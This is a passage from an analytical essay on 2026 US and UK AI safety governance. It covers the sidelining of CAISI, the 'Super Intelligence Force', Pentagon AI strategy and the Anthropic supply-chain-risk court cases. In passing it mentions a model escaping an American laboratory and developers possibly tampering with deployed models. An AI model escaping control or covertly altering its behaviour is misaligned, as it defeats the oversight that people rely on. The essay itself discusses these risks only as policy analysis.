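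Critics also worry about the White House's growing part in the centre's work. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about this. The arrangement may be connected with the White House's October plan to take three senior officials from the centre. Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. This danger would come from officials doing companies a favour, whereas critics of security agencies usually describe one that comes from a contest with China.

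### The June 2026 memorandum

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed the memorandum on speeding up military and intelligence use of AI. The Journal reported that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of war and energy, the heads of the CIA and FBI, and the national cyber director, but not to the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

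Biden's 2024 memorandum also dealt with AI and national security, but it made CAISI the companies' main contact and gave it the lead on several kinds of test. Leaving the Commerce Department off the list does not abolish those functions, and CAISI's agreements with developers continued. But an office that the president leaves out of his instructions has a weaker claim when larger agencies want the same work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, raised a different objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It complained that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while pressing agencies to adopt AI faster.

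### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, who had been director of national intelligence for only two months, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, is also a member. According to the announcement, the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

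Trump put leadership ahead of protecting Americans' interests. In the post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he gave the force the task of ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and mentioned protecting those interests second. Clayton argued that the two aims are one, because "being first will better enable us to address those risks". This is plausible for dangers from adversaries, since a country with better AI can probably defend its networks better. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because being the most advanced in the world does not make a model that escapes from an American laboratory any safer, and hurrying to be first may make an escape more likely.

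The White House has published little about how the force will work, and most of what is known of its charter comes from press reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, members will study biological threats and risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water. They will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. No federal law written for AI requires this now. If the force recommended such a duty, it would help reduce risk, even with an intelligence chief in charge.

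The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gave preventing overregulation as one of the force's purposes. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, but it may be due later if they began when he formally established the force. The White House said in November that he had done so.

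Clayton's career makes it harder to predict what he will recommend. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's books and order it to hold more capital, so an AI regulator with similar powers would be fairly strong. But Clayton has also said he expects rules to develop through dialogue, which sounds closer to the voluntary accord companies signed in September.

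Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael presents model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism is a little weaker because the leaders include a consumer regulator and the reported charter includes civil liberties. It is harder to answer Lori Trahan's objection that Congress has not authorized the force, so a later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

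### Why the two institutes diverged

The quarrel with Anthropic is probably the best explanation for the director's removal in April, though this explanation rests on what some unnamed officials believed. The quarrel explains little of what followed, because the halt on publication covered every developer's models and OpenAI was among the companies defending CAISI.

CAISI was easy to overrule because an office with $10 million a year and no settled leader can hardly resist the national cyber director. But its small size does not explain why anyone wanted to silence it, since CAISI was just as small when it published its comparison with DeepSeek. AISI's larger budget lets it do more research but gives it no legal protection, as Kyle's instructions to it showed.

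The administration's general dislike of regulation is a stronger candidate explanation. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and in September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An American official who wrote a letter like the one from AISI's directors would have contradicted the president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of winning the AI race against China.

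This explanation cannot account for the timing, because Trump and Lutnick held much the same views in 2025, when CAISI was publishing freely. By June 2026 Mythos had alarmed officials, and Cairncross and Bessent had gained more say over testing. People who wanted lighter regulation, such as Sacks, had reason to worry about both the old testers and the new ones. According to the Journal's sources, the request for silence came from the officials who wanted more attention to security. If those sources are right, the halt is evidence for the critics of national-security ownership, because it left outsiders unable to check the tests.

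The American case is evidence about who controls decisions more than about which department a body belongs to. CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department throughout, and Bessent himself runs a civil department. White House officials could direct CAISI's work without moving it, so being in a civil department offers little protection when the president's staff want something else. Defence and intelligence agencies have not yet run either institute, so nobody knows whether the institutes would have published more or less under them.

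Britain also has less to lose by warning about AI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, but no British government expects to lead the world in frontier models, so AISI can publish an alarming finding without seeming to hand China an advantage. This fits the critics' view that safety gets pushed aside because of rivalry between states. American officials might therefore find AISI's openness hard to copy, whichever part of government owned their own institute.

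British ministers could do to AISI what the White House has done to CAISI. The institute published its letter because Burnham asked it to, and a prime minister who thought as Trump does could ask it not to publish. The bills to write CAISI into American law would stop the White House from doing the same again only if they also required the centre to publish its findings and made its director hard to dismiss.

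## Defence AI offices and limits on military use since 2023

Defence ministries run AI offices, and some have done safety work. In 2023 and 2024 the Pentagon and Britain's Ministry of Defence produced rules and tools to keep military AI reliable and under human control. The Pentagon's leaders then gave more priority to speed, and in early 2026 they tried to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. This record is the most direct test so far of premise 4, that security officials will spend their resources on risk reduction.

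### Rules written in 2023 and 2024

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate for each weapon.

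Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Most new types also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as those that a sailor supervises to protect a ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

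These rules directly address unintended harm, so a defence ministry can evidently take that kind of risk seriously. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the rules work, because the Pentagon does not publish how many weapons have gone through the review or been rejected. In December 2024 Congress asked for yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, published a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. It takes a project team through a series of questions, from the first idea to monitoring after deployment, and suggests software for checking each risk. It builds on five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The toolkit is voluntary, and CDAO has published no figures on how many teams use it or whether their systems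 fail less often.

In August 2023 the Pentagon also set up Task Force Lima, under CDAO, to work out where generative AI would help the armed forces and where it was too risky. The task force collected more than 200 proposed uses and closed in December 2024. CDAO replaced it with a Rapid Capabilities Cell to get such tools into use quickly, so the shift towards speed began under President Biden.

CDAO's best-documented safety result came from a smaller exercise, which tested chatbots for military medicine. In January 2025 it reported that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had found over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The faults were unintended, and a test designed only to detect enemy interference would have missed them. But the exercise covered medical advice and note-taking, not weapons.

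Britain's written rules are stricter. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which its staff must follow for every use of AI, from office software to weapons. Each main branch of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess and record ethical and safety risks, and the riskiest projects may need approval from ministers. The ministry has not published compliance figures either. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee reported a gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and reality, but its main concern was that the armed forces were adopting AI too slowly.

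American auditors have mostly examined more basic matters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's list of its AI projects was incomplete. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce. The incomplete list matters for safety because nobody can check whether an unlisted project follows the rules. The reports do not show how many of the listed projects complied.

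### Fewer testers and a new chain of command

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, now the secretary of war, cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office from 94 to 46 and ended its use of contractors. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other testing and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The law still requires the tests, so the office has the same duties with about half the staff. Six months before the cut, it had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which need more specialists to test.

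In August 2025 CDAO also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to develop new technology. In January 2026 a further memorandum made the under secretary the department's single chief technology officer, according to AFACPO (2026), a website that carries defence-acquisition news.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Military AI now depended heavily on models built by outside companies, which had their own rules about how customers could use them.

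### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026. He described military AI as a race and told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" would lead this effort, including one on swarms and one on AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

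Hegseth told his staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which supports the critics of security ownership in nearly their own words. By "alignment" he may have partly meant agreement among Pentagon offices, as well as what AI researchers mean by the word, but either way he was telling staff to accept more risk in order to move faster.

The instructions to CDAO follow the same priority. Its staff must:

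- measure how fast the projects deploy AI, and report monthly
- rank other AI projects across the department by speed and impact
- measure how much people use AI systems and what difference the systems make to missions
- get the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release

Future funding depends mainly on the figures for use and impact. A system that fails badly might score poorly on impact, but the public part of the strategy does not require a count of errors or accidents. The classified annexes might require one.

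Hegseth's instructions on testing are less clear. He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, test and evaluation, and contracting, among other things. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regarded testing itself as an obstacle. Defense One (2026) also counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers, although Hegseth addressed responsible AI under a separate heading.

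Hegseth also told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09, which requires senior review of autonomous weapons, is department policy, and Hegseth did not exempt it. The board could therefore apparently waive that review, though this does not mean it has done so. The board cannot waive tests that Congress wrote into law, but a smaller office now has to carry them out.

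Under the heading on responsible AI, Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to add the words "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services. Anthropic's contract terms did not allow all lawful uses.

### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use it for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

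These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The department's own security staff had seen no problem with the limits and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives AI models to the department's three million staff. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The concern about accidents might lapse as models improve, but better models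 would make the concern about harm from one's own government more pressing.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

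On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and banned military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even in work unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

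Civil agencies obeyed as quickly as military ones. The State Department, the Treasury and the federal housing regulator began dropping Claude within days. The nuclear-weapons agency NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, which may have interrupted the partnership that produced the nuclear classifier.

### Two designations and two courts

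Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), so the rulings can have conflicting effects without contradicting each other on the law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
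| Spring 2026 | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In March, Judge Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's contractor ban and the first designation while the case continued. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not yet decided whether the second designation was lawful.

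The government's technical case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had dropped this point, after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with the next version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. The remaining difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, and Michael's memorandum linked this mainly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

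Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that a contract dispute did not make the company an adversary. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", which Lin thought hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a threat.

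Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. But she cancelled the designation and made the March injunction permanent. She also refused the government even a short delay, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

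Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The law behind it covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions". He based the ruling on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

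The two courts focused on different restrictions, Lin on the contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce, and Katsas on training, which changes what a model will do. Some evidence supports Katsas's concern. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. But Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the Pentagon had a special version with fewer restrictions.

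Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", and his spokesman said the ruling completely validated the Pentagon's position.

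The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. It does not restore Trump's government-wide ban or the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

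### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, and that Amodei was not elected. In its view, if a supplier's terms of service can forbid a lawful operation, a private company controls part of the country's defence policy. Another supplier might object to something that most people support, such as helping an ally or targeting a particular enemy. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarizes the department's position as a general rule that once the Pentagon has bought any technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

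Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company was also willing to support offensive cyber operations, so it did not object to military work in general.

Officials also argued that a restriction could delay a response in an emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A crew under drone attack may have only seconds to respond and can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin read the same conversation as an offer to be flexible rather than a demand for a place in the chain of command. Both descriptions could be accurate, but an exception that depends on a phone call is still a poor arrangement in a war.

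The hardest part of the argument to answer is that nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do. At a July hearing government lawyers called models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Developers also replace them every few months, so the department has to trust each new version. In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank allied with Trump, accepted that Anthropic may criticize the government and decline its business, but complained that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful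 uses.

Opacity is a problem with every supplier, though. A model from OpenAI or xAI could also contain hidden refusals or behave unexpectedly. If the Pentagon cannot predict what a model will do, it has a strong reason to invest in testing, but in 2025 it cut its independent test office by half.

"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles of people no court has authorized them to watch. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but the most specific American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. An elected government should decide what is lawful, but on these two subjects Congress has left much of the decision to the department that wants the capability.

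### What the dispute shows

The dispute began over who sets the limits. In the undisputed account of the February meeting, Hegseth objected to a supplier's veto, not to Anthropic's assessment of its own model. He did not claim that Claude was ready to control weapons by itself. The Pentagon could have agreed with Anthropic on every technical point and still refused the contract terms. Reasonable people can side with the government on this and still want strict limits on both uses.

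The conflict over limits does not explain the punishment. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could buy from at least three other suppliers. Banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated work did not make military systems more reliable. Lin's finding of retaliation fits these facts better than the government's account does, because she relied on what officials wrote at the time. Her finding does not settle the matter, since the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim against the other designation and an appeal against Lin's earlier injunction was still on hold in August.

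The January memorandum is better evidence than the designation on the separate question of whether the Pentagon subordinated safety. In it, Hegseth set out the trade-off between speed and alignment before the dispute became public, and applied it to every supplier. The memorandum supports the critics' view of premise 4, but one secretary's priorities don't prove that every defence ministry would choose the same way. The Pentagon also wrote Directive 3000.09. Its leaders changed between 2023 and 2026 while its mission stayed the same, and the directive, the toolkit and CDAO's place in the department all depended on those leaders.

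The designation may harm safety more than anyone intended. Seventeen former security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Katsas's reasoning strengthens this concern, because training a model to refuse some tasks is one of the main ways developers make it safe. The ruling concerns only functions that the Pentagon considers necessary and authorized by contract, so it gives officials no obvious reason to punish a company for training its public model not to help with nerve agents. But a developer that wants defence work now has a reason not to disclose its model's weaknesses in military use,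 which it may know better than anyone else.

The Pentagon's part in ozone policy was easier to settle because Congress had already decided that the chemicals should be limited, so the Pentagon did not have to argue the point with a solvent maker. Congress could likewise pass laws on AI surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. Those laws would answer the Pentagon's objection to unelected executives setting limits, and they would bind every supplier and every later secretary of war.
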